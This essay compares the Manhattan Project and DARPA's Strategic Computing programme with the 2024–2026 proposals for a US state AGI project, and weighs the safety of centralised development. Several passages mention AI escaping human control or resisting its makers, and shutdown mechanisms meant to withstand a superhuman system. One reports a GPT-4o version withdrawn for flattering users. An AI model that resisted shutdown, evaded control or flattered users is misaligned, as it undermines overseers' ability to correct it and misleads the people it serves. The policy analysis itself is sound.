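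The work soon outgrew university laboratories. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt's advisers handed construction to the army, which created the Manhattan Engineer District in August and put Brigadier General Leslie Groves in charge in September. Groves limited each scientist to the information his own task required. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) puts the project's total cost at $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars.

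The two men behind the letter had little say by then. The army refused Einstein a security clearance in 1940, so he never worked on the bomb. Szilard joined the project's laboratory in Chicago, where he quarrelled with Groves about secrecy. In October 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but the secretary of war declined to sign it.

### What the scientists could still change

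In November 1944, American investigators following the armies into Europe learned from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The German army had given up control of the research in 1942, and German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Martin and Halina consider Hitler's bomb project a dud. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Einstein later said that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that Germany would fail.

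The atomic bomb project continued after the fear of a German bomb, the original reason for it, had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, resigned at the end of 1944, and hardly anyone followed him. By then the government had built factories and hired many thousands of staff, and it was still at war with Japan.

In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, and to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island. The group predicted that a surprise attack would set off an arms race, cost the United States moral authority, and make international control harder. A panel of four senior physicists, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. So the officials who rejected Franck's advice could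 point to scientists who disagreed with him.

Szilard tried once more with a petition of 17 July, which about seventy scientists signed. It asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. The petition went through army channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

The scientists did better after the war, when they could make their case to Congress in public. The War Department backed a bill in October 1945 that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Szilard and other physicists came to Washington to lobby against it, and it failed. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put a commission of five civilians in charge instead.

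The Act still created a state monopoly. It made the commission the owner of all US fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it, though private contractors continued to run many of the plants. Information about making atomic weapons became secret by law from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person did not work for the government. Congress loosened the monopoly on civilian reactors in 1954. The American monopoly on the bomb had already ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union, which the 1939 letter had not mentioned, tested its own.

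### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the autumn of 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, and a ten-year project began the next year. Each earlier generation had used a new kind of hardware, starting with vacuum tubes. The new machines would run many processors at once and use logic to reason from stored knowledge. In a review of a book about the project, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that the plan promised important advances without committing anybody to a specific level of performance (SAILDART, 1983).

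The book was *The Fifth Generation* (1983) by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. They argued that Japan was about to dominate a technology that Americans had invented, and they urged a national effort that included a national centre for "knowledge technology". The magazine Compute! (1983) described the book as "a call to arms" and denied that it was a scare story meant to justify trade barriers. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine text under both their names, presents the technology as a strategic asset, opening with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on how knowledge brings victory in war.

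Many of Feigenbaum's colleagues thought he was exaggerating and called him "chicken little". Congress took him much more seriously, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned and then stopped funding. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He also recommended DARPA, which had paid for much of his research, as one of the bodies that could meet the Japanese challenge. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a computing programme, and Battista recommended substantially more.

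Cooper didn't believe in the threat. He and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path. But the alarm was useful to them. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper told the historians, and he admitted he had gone there partly to collect material for the argument.

Kahn had already written his first proposal in September 1982, before the book came out. He thought that cuts in the 1970s had left American computer science underfunded, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He cited Japanese spending as the reason to act and asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. By the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the foreign threat, but the research was much the same. Feigenbaum and McCorduck made it easier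 for Congress to approve a programme that DARPA already wanted.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Kahn wanted money for basic research and thought no one could predict what it would produce. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for things soldiers could use, and his view prevailed. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly hired computer scientist, rewrite the proposal around military applications. Kahn disliked the result so much that he would supply the missing timetables only if the document carried no author's name.

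DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated 28 October, estimates that the plan would cost about $600 million over its first five years, starting with $50 million in the 1984 budget year and rising to $95 million and then $150 million. DARPA aimed to develop a broad range of "machine intelligence technology" and demonstrate it in an unmanned vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA looked forward to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out distant reconnaissance and attack. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December.

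The army's vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way, inspect a target and report back. The planners calculated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, applying rules 7,000 times a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. To see, the vehicle would also need a computer that could process images hundreds of times faster than ordinary machines then could. All these parts had to be ready on schedule and work together, although nobody had yet invented several of them.

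Some experts said at the time that this was unrealistic. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the programme in December 1984, but two of its panel members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. Robert Everett, who had helped to design the country's air-defence computers, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster machines. Roland and Shiman observe that the dissent appeared deep in a favourable report and came after funding had begun.

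Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of an online discussion at a Xerox laboratory, objected for a different reason. Its members did not want computers that could decide to kill, and their greatest fear was that software errors in a missile-defence system might start a nuclear war. They came close to worrying about loss of control, but they expected the danger to come from unreliable machines rather than very capable ones. Their opposition backfired by making the programme look more credible inside the Pentagon.

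Kahn, Cooper and Conway had all left DARPA by the end of 1985. Their successors kept changing the programme's methods, and budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 took much of its money. Expert systems never became the general reasoning tool the plan depended on, and no program could turn a camera's data into a reliable picture of the surroundings. DARPA cancelled the army's vehicle and the pilot's assistant. Computer hardware advanced quickly, so from about 1989 managers redirected the effort towards speed for scientific calculation. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1.0 billion without producing machine intelligence. DARPA did not announce that the programme had failed, and Congress did not ask it to account for the result.

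The money still bought useful things. Speech recognition work met or exceeded its goals, the navy got two planning systems, and a logistics program helped the United States move supplies in the Gulf War of 1991. Researchers also showed that computers with very many processors could do practical work.

Japan's ten-year project failed commercially, though it produced advances in programming languages. Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, and they give several other programmes part of the credit. Feigenbaum later chaired a panel on Japanese expert systems, and its report came out in 1993 with little fanfare, according to the Stanford University News Service. He found Japanese companies adopting such systems readily and "without endless analysis". Japan had been good at applying a modest kind of AI, but the takeover that Congress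 had feared did not happen.

### How the two cases compare

| | Atomic bomb | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Was the technology feasible? | Yes, within three years of the army's taking over | No, although several parts of it worked |
| Was the rival close? | No | No |
| Who kept control? | The army, then a state commission | Universities and companies, with DARPA choosing what to fund |
| Could the persuaders steer the result? | Not on the use of the bomb; partly on civilian control | Very little |

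The experts who raised the alarm were wrong about the rival both times, but their mistakes differed. Einstein and Szilard could not have found out what was happening in German laboratories, and it was reasonable to worry about the country that had led the world in physics. Japan, by contrast, announced its plans at a conference and let visitors in. Cooper looked, decided the threat was weak, and kept citing it to Congress. An official can therefore use an advocate's warning without believing it, and checking the facts does not help much if the person checking has a budget to defend.

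Feasibility was easier to judge in advance than the table suggests. Martin and Halina point out that physicists had worked out the main principles of the atomic nucleus before 1942, which left a huge but well-defined engineering problem. DARPA had no comparable theory of how machines could reason or see. Brooks and Everett noticed this difference in 1984. If an official had asked DARPA's planners for a specific estimate, like the one the British gave in 1941, they could have given target speeds but could not have explained how to build a system that would reach them.

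In 1942 the United States was fighting a world war and had no atomic industry to object to state control. In the 1980s there was no such war, and the computer companies already existed. DARPA never tried to own these companies, but it bought machines from those it favoured, and by 1993 two of them had about two thirds of the market for highly parallel computers. The White House of the first President Bush objected even to officials picking commercial winners, so Craig Fields, a later DARPA director, lost his job in April 1990 after the agency put money into an American company that was courting Japanese investors. Fear of a rival was enough to persuade Congress to provide money, but it did not lead to anything like the Atomic Energy Act.

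In both cases, the persuaders lost influence once the government had its own staff and plans. By 1945 the government could ignore Szilard because it did not need him to finish the bomb. Feigenbaum had wanted a national effort in AI, but within six years the government was moving the money towards fast arithmetic. Around 1990, he and other leading AI researchers visited DARPA and helped persuade a new manager, Barry Boehm, to restore some of the funding AI had lost. Szilard had less influence than this with the army, though he had wanted more.

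### Limits of the comparison

Two cases cannot settle whether advocates should persuade governments about AGI. Both come from one country, and both are famous because the persuasion worked. A fair test would also include warnings that officials ignored and dangerous technologies that no government pursued because nobody pointed them out, but such cases leave few records. Neither history shows what would have happened without the campaign. The chance that events would have convinced the government anyway (*p* in the worked example above) was probably high in 1941 because of the British findings, and DARPA wanted its programme before the book appeared. If so, neither campaign changed events as much as its reputation suggests.

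Recent proposals for a state AGI project borrow the Manhattan Project's name, which Martin and Halina complain implies a promise of success. They list several conditions that the bomb project had and AI lacked in 2019. Refugees from Europe had gathered much of the world's expertise in one country, the war allowed the government to put those people to work in secret on one goal, and everyone knew after the first test that the project had succeeded. AI researchers worked for competing companies and disagreed, as they still do in 2026, about what would count as AGI. Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a better comparison, because private firms built it piecemeal and regulation followed.

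Their argument about missing principles has held up less well. They thought a crash programme would be a poor bet while nobody understood how intelligence works. OpenAI and Anthropic still have no settled theory of intelligence, yet the systems they released in 2026 can find security flaws or help to prove theorems. This progress doesn't show that AGI is near, but it does make feasibility harder to judge than it was for the bomb.

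The comparison with the Fifth Generation fails at a similar point. Feigenbaum's expert systems depended on hand-written rules, and adding more rules did not make them general. Current models learn from data and already do a wide range of tasks. An official who remembers the 1980s has good reason to distrust claims about a rival's secret lead, but less reason to assume the technology will disappoint again.

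Neither case shows how a government acts when it believes a technology could escape human control. The bomb's designers did consider whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, regardless of who dropped it. Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, calculated in 1942 that it could not, and later work supported his result. The physicists could settle the question by calculation because they knew how the nuclei in air behave. Nobody can do the same for an AGI that might resist its makers, so a minister who asked for such a calculation would get a range of expert opinions.

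## The 2024 calls for a state AGI project

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might build it. An earlier exchange on an online forum shows their reasons for and against the idea. One contributor asked why nobody was proposing to nationalise AI. The contributor suggested that the US government could forbid private companies to work on the largest models, set up an agency to build a safe AGI, and hire the researchers who lost their jobs to the ban. Everyone would then be on the same team, and companies would no longer race one another.

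Another contributor replied that a race between countries might be worse than a race between companies. The first suggested that the government could avoid this by presenting the project as work for all humanity and inviting researchers from every nation. The second doubted that the government would do so, because its most prominent message about AI was that America wanted to stay ahead of China, whereas the companies at least talked about public benefit. If governments came to see AGI as a weapon, they might sabotage each other's laboratories, as the United States and Israel had sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The second contributor thought most people who worried about catastrophe would oppose nationalisation for now, but might reconsider once more people who understood the danger worked in government.

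Both treated nationalisation as something advocates could choose to support or oppose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it would happen whatever advocates wanted.

### From GPT-4 to a government project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, came out on 4 June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than its makers. He forecasts how the technology will develop and, from that, what the state will do.

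Aschenbrenner likened the abilities of GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of a preschool child, and the abilities of GPT-4, released in 2023, to those of a bright high-school student. He attributed the improvement partly to the computing power used in training, which he estimated was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year. Better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation, added about another half. On these estimates, the two together make training about ten times as effective each year, and ten thousand times as effective over four years. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or work through a problem in steps. If all this continued, another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would come by 2027, and he found it "strikingly plausible" that the result would be AGI, by which he meant a system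 able to do the job of an AI researcher.

A company with one such artificial AI researcher could run millions of copies of it, and Aschenbrenner thought they might make a decade of progress in a year or less. Superintelligence could then follow AGI quickly.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where he infers ability from computing power. The trend lines show how much goes into training, but the school ages are only an analogy, and nobody can calculate from a ten-thousandfold increase what the resulting system will be able to do. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But *Control Plane*, a newsletter essay, credits Aschenbrenner with getting the broad course of AI right since then.

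If AGI is close, the means of building it are worth stealing. A spy could take a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run a copy without paying to train it, or take the methods and train a new model. Aschenbrenner thought that protecting both from a foreign intelligence service would take an immense effort and that the companies were not on track. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

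He worried about China because he expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought China could still catch up, and that a dictatorship which got there first might make itself permanent. He also thought that controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved problem, and that failure could be catastrophic. He therefore held all three of the beliefs that officials might be persuaded of, namely that AGI is imminent, that it has strategic value and that people could lose control of it. He reconciled the last two by arguing that the United States needed a comfortable lead to have time to work on safety, which was another reason to stop the leaks.

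He concluded from this that the security agencies would step in. *Situational Awareness* predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In an interview quoted in *Control Plane*, he described it as a joint venture that would include the cloud-computing companies, which would make it a form of soft nationalisation.

### Did he predict the project or urge it?

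Aschenbrenner's readers disagree about this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness*, takes him to mean that nationalisation is inevitable and that planning for it might as well start now. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his statement that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry" and says that three pages later he calls for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history.

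The text supports Aaronson on whether there will be a project. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, and he expects officials to act once they see what the systems can do, whether or not anyone lobbies them. But he also thinks a government takeover would be better than leaving the companies in charge, because he considers no start-up fit to handle superintelligence and prefers a government chain of command to a company's board. He urges people to prepare for the takeover, the laboratories to tighten their security at once, and America to keep its lead, though he does not campaign for a law to bring the takeover about.

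An official might not notice the difference. If an expert tells her that the state will eventually take charge of AGI, and that doing it late would be dangerous, she has a reason to do it now. Leicht's complaint about securitisation, that predicting a takeover helps to cause one, applies most to Aschenbrenner.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the prediction. If AGI were a single device like the atomic bomb, a government that wanted to keep it secret would have to control the people making it. If it is more like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge, the government can keep its weapons secret without owning the source. Most military technology works this way. An air force needs secret aircraft, for instance, but doesn't need to own the aluminium industry.

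This is a good reply to the claim that nationalisation must happen, but the two categories overlap more than it implies. OpenAI sells Astra to businesses as a general product, but with the right tools it can also break into well-protected computer systems. A government may worry about a supply of intelligence that takes so little work to turn into a weapon. It could still restrict who gets the dangerous version without taking over the company.

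Besides its historical argument about threats to humanity, *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises him for never properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Both faults make the state project look more necessary, because if two governments could verify an agreement to stop, neither would need a project to beat the other.

### The commission's proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on what trade with China means for American security. It can advise Congress but cannot make law or fund its proposals. All 12 members voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress*, which it submitted on 19 November 2024. The report makes 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners considered most important. The first of those ten is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like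 program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then add that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description matches the common usage of AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence. An official running the programme would not know which to build, or when to announce that the country had it.

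Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the funding for those contracts. A company that has to build a data centre and a power supply wants assurance that its customer will keep paying for several years. Congress would also direct the defence secretary to give a "DX" rating to items that AI development depends on. Under the system that implements the Defense Production Act's priority powers, suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, including ordinary military orders. If a manufacturer had promised its next batch of electrical transformers to a hospital and then received a DX order from an AGI data centre, the hospital would have to wait.

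Neither measure would transfer ownership of a company, so the commission was not proposing nationalisation in the strict sense. It wanted the state to set the goal and pay private firms to reach it. The recommendation includes no budget, no department to run the programme and nothing about how to keep an AGI under control. Of the three beliefs, the commissioners acted on the one about strategic value, and they made racing part of the programme's purpose.

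### Was China racing to AGI?

One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's evidence, in a chapter of the full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), shows that the Chinese government cares a great deal about AI. In 2017 the State Council adopted a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. One estimate puts state-led investment in the chip industry at more than $150 billion since 2014, not including a further fund of $47.5 billion. Officials planned to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The army awarded almost 2,000 contracts between April and November 2020, and 119 of them appeared to relate directly to AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and intelligence gathering.

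The same chapter finds the United States ahead in most of what AI requires. China was around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders put its generative models at least a year behind American ones, and Alibaba's chairman said at least two. Some analysts, however, thought the best Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-4 by certain measures. The Chinese government also made its own companies' work harder by requiring them to test each model with between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to make sure the answers were politically safe.

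None of this is evidence of a project to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through all 793 pages, and reports in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the few mentions of AGI all appear where the text recommends that America race to build it. He notes that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan in 2030. That is an ambitious but ordinary industrial target, and a government that expected machines to take over most intellectual work would presumably have set a much higher one. Lovely also found elementary mistakes, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. He asked Helberg for his evidence and got no answer.

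Lovely does not claim to know that China had no such project, but he published a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen relaying what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu, who is usually impressed by Chinese technology, had found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he spoke to expected to let the Americans take the risks and then copy the results cheaply. One person's account of private conversations is weak evidence, but the commission published no evidence to the contrary.

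Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and alarmed many people in Washington. It suggested that the gap between American and Chinese models was narrower than the commission's sources had thought. But one company catching up did not show that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI, and most of the people who cited DeepSeek as proof of a secret government programme had no direct knowledge of one. In 1983, Americans similarly inferred much more from Japan's spending on advanced computers than it showed.

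Branwen asked what would happen if America won. If it got AGI a year before China and showed it off, Branwen argued, Beijing would declare an emergency and start racing, which it had not been doing before. The American government would then have a year to hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, license the technology to China, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Branwen thought that anyone who could not say which of these they would do had no reason to race. The commission recommended acquiring AGI but did not say what America should do with its lead.

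### Tegmark and the critics of AGI realism

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, answered the commission the next day. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he calls the race to AGI "a suicide race". He argues that any system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. Nobody knows how to predict or control the result, and countries racing each other will have no time to find out. He thinks the AI would end up with the power instead of the country that won the race.

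Tegmark argues against the strategic value of AGI on the grounds that whoever built it would lose control of it. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether China is racing, since the outcome would be the same whoever won. For officials who want to strengthen the country, he offers an alternative in which the government builds "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence, and doesn't build AGI.

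He weakened a serious argument by overstating it. He accused the commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but its recommendation does not address whether AGI can be controlled. He also appealed to a scientific consensus, citing the 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined other experts in warning about extinction. The signatories asked governments to treat that risk as a global priority, but they did not say that control was impossible, and the three companies continued to build AI.

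A second group of critics accepted that AI mattered for national security but disputed the conclusions drawn from this. Aschenbrenner had summed up his outlook, "AGI realism", in three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and the people in charge must not botch it. Early in 2025 a student of international relations published a long reply on a forum, arguing that better technology often fails to win wars because countries fight most of them with limited effort for limited aims. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet after spending $2.3 trillion on the war there, the United States left in 2021 and the Taliban returned.

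The example is less reassuring than it looks. Superintelligence might make wars so easy to fight that governments would no longer lose the political will to continue them. The student recognised this possibility but thought it too uncertain to plan around. A government deciding whether to race with China also faces a rival with nuclear weapons, so even a small chance of total defeat weighs heavily in its decision.

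The reply is more convincing about what leadership would bring. Countries tend to band together against one that dominates them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested that if chip controls gave America and its allies a temporary lead, AI that helps to build better AI might make that lead last. But if progress is gradual, rivals can catch up, and the leader can stay ahead only by threatening or attacking them. That would bring back the nuclear dangers of the Cold War, which the world survived partly by luck.

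The student wanted the security agencies to be more selective about AI, not to ignore it. They could treat the open release of very capable models, or the use of AI in weapons, as a threat without treating every advance as one. Nuclear diplomacy had gained from similar distinctions, such as the one between large weapons meant to cripple a country and small ones meant for a battlefield. Export controls could continue alongside talks with Beijing. The student was not sure that the American government would listen and thought it might already be too late.

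### Beall's case for preparing the government

In his May 2025 talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall (2025), who had worked on AI in the Pentagon, complained instead that many people who feared AGI had avoided Washington because they thought talking about it there would speed up its arrival. As a result, he believed, many officials either did not know that AGI might come soon or did not take the possibility seriously. He said they had perhaps 1,000 days to prepare, or until February 2028.

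Beall separated two races that the commission had treated as one. The first is an ordinary contest with China for economic and military strength, and he wanted America to win it with more power stations, faster military adoption of AI, and tighter controls on chips and cloud services. The second is the race to AGI, which he thought could not be won, "only survived". For this one he wanted a treaty with China and shutdown mechanisms that a superhuman system could not override. Like the commission, he invoked the Manhattan Project, but he wanted funding on that scale for research on controlling AI.

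To keep officials informed, he proposed that the laboratories tell the government much more about their work, and that the government run classified tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control and watch for signs of foreign AGI programmes. He listed nationalisation last, as an option the government should prepare but hope not to use. He would consider it if AGI threatened the constitutional order or gave somebody enough power to endanger checks and balances. The government might then need a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which allies could join.

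Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in because of China, whereas Beall would have it step in if the constitution were threatened at home. Beall's order of steps is sensible, since inspectors and tests are useful even if the state never takes over the laboratories. But he does not explain who would decide when a takeover was needed. A president who wanted control of the laboratories could say that a company was becoming too powerful and use the plans already prepared. It is also hard to try to dominate the race in ordinary commercial AI while withdrawing from the race to AGI, as Beall proposes. Both use the same chips and power stations, so Chinese officials would have trouble believing that America had left the AGI race.

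### What the government did next

In February 2025 two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still promoting the proposal. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little for regulating AI companies. The largest AI project of that winter, Stargate, was private. OpenAI and its partners had announced it at the White House in January as a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

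Officials did start using the comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" in an April 2025 announcement naming 16 federal sites where companies might build data centres. On 24 November Trump signed an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

The Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific research. The order required the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models on that data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of the research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the system on one of them. In December it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including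 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies kept their own models and other customers.

This is a state AI project, but the order does not set AGI as a goal. It also lacks the two measures the commission asked for, the special contracting authority from Congress and the DX rating. A system for automating research is arguably a step towards AGI as Aschenbrenner defined it, and a later government could build on it. In 2025, though, officials adopted the commission's comparison but not its programme. Congress did something closer to what Beall wanted. The annual defence act, which Trump signed that December, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and how to respond to it.

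The documents offer little evidence that Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay led to the commission's recommendation that November, or that the recommendation led to the Genesis Mission a year later. The essay did reach people close to power, since Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it in September 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits it with making the idea of a state AGI project mainstream, which is evidence of influence on other advocates. But the commission had held its hearing on emerging technology in February 2024, before the essay appeared, and its report does not explain where the proposal for an AGI programme came from. Helberg, who supported the recommendation, joined the State Department in October 2025 as under secretary for economic affairs, a senior post but not one in charge of the national laboratories.

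The Energy Department also had its own reason to mention the Manhattan Project, because several of its laboratories began as part of that project, as the order states. A speechwriter there could easily have thought of the comparison without Aschenbrenner. Without minutes, drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the order, we can conclude only that the advocates made an already well-known phrase more familiar.

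The public record to early December 2026 gives no sign that the United States has a state AGI project, which Aschenbrenner expected in 2027 or 2028. In March 2026 Sam Altman was still talking about a government takeover as a possibility. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that he did not know what would happen. In November OpenAI was still developing and releasing its own models. A classified programme may exist, but it would have to obtain scarce chips and researchers without AI companies talking about it.

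## Whether a single government-run AGI project would be safer

The main safety argument for a state AGI project is that a government could put the leading researchers in one guarded organisation, where they would no longer have to rush to beat another company. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project for the United States and its allies with several competing ones. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would give too few people too much power. The group is very unsure of this, and its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising the work would help.

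The answer depends on how well each arrangement would protect models from theft, how much racing it would cause, who would end up with power, and whether a government could run such a project at all.

### Protecting models from theft

Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in partly because he thought the companies could not protect their models' weights from Chinese spies. A government project would have the state's best security and fewer systems to defend. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. When several companies have leading models, a thief can also target the one with the weakest security.

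However, a single project could become a larger target. Suppose the government merges three laboratories of 100 staff each and, in its hurry to beat China, hires until the project has 1,000. Spies then have 1,000 people to bribe or threaten instead of 300. Rival states would also attack a national project harder, and perhaps sooner, before its defences were ready. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that extreme secrecy may deter good researchers, and that an enemy can destroy one central site more easily than several. The Manhattan Project, despite its secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

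Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them. The added security would stop criminals and weaker states more reliably than it would stop China, which is highly skilled and, in a race, would have the strongest motive. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case, because he was worried about theft by China. The government could also protect several companies itself, or require them to meet strict security standards, without merging them. Forethought says that its researchers are not security experts and that it could be wrong about centralisation if only a single project can be made secure enough.

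### Racing between companies

Competition seems to make AI companies less careful. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that disagree about how dangerous a race would be. The evidence on companies comes from Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Companies once held some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the acceleration. But companies kept releasing models with faults they could have found beforehand, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

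A single project would end this competition, but Forethought expects the benefit to be smaller than it might seem, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulators could restrain separate companies. Competition can also give companies reasons to find faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research in order to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can recognise them. Brundage's examples suggest that the pressure to release was stronger in 2025. A single project therefore probably has an advantage here, but its size depends on what regulators could otherwise achieve, and Forethought concedes that good regulation is hard in such a new field.

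Herd's point that fewer projects mean fewer chances of an accident also favours a single project, but safety would then depend on one set of managers. When several companies are developing AGI, one careful laboratory might find a reliable way to control advanced AI and share it with the others, or prove that the usual training methods produce systems that seek power. If the managers of a single project were careless, no other Western laboratory could do this work for them.

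### Racing between states

If the West pooled its computing power, it might gain the comfortable lead over China that Aschenbrenner wanted, and so have time to stop and work on safety before building superintelligence.

A single project would extend the American lead only if China did not respond. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and pooling its chips adds another six. If China then merges its laboratories and gains eight, the American lead shrinks to ten months. Forethought adds that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project, and that China might try to slow it too, for example by blockading Taiwan. A president who had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it politically difficult to announce a pause.

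Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, think this kind of contest would suit China. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they write that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. China can also partly make up for American chip controls with older chips, more efficient use of them and plentiful data.

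### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept two assumptions made by people who want to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman focus on superintelligence rather than AGI because AGI might spread gradually through many economies, and a country could then gain more by using it well than by building it first.

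The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved too suddenly for rivals to catch up or interfere. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since otherwise a rival could still threaten to destroy American cities. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

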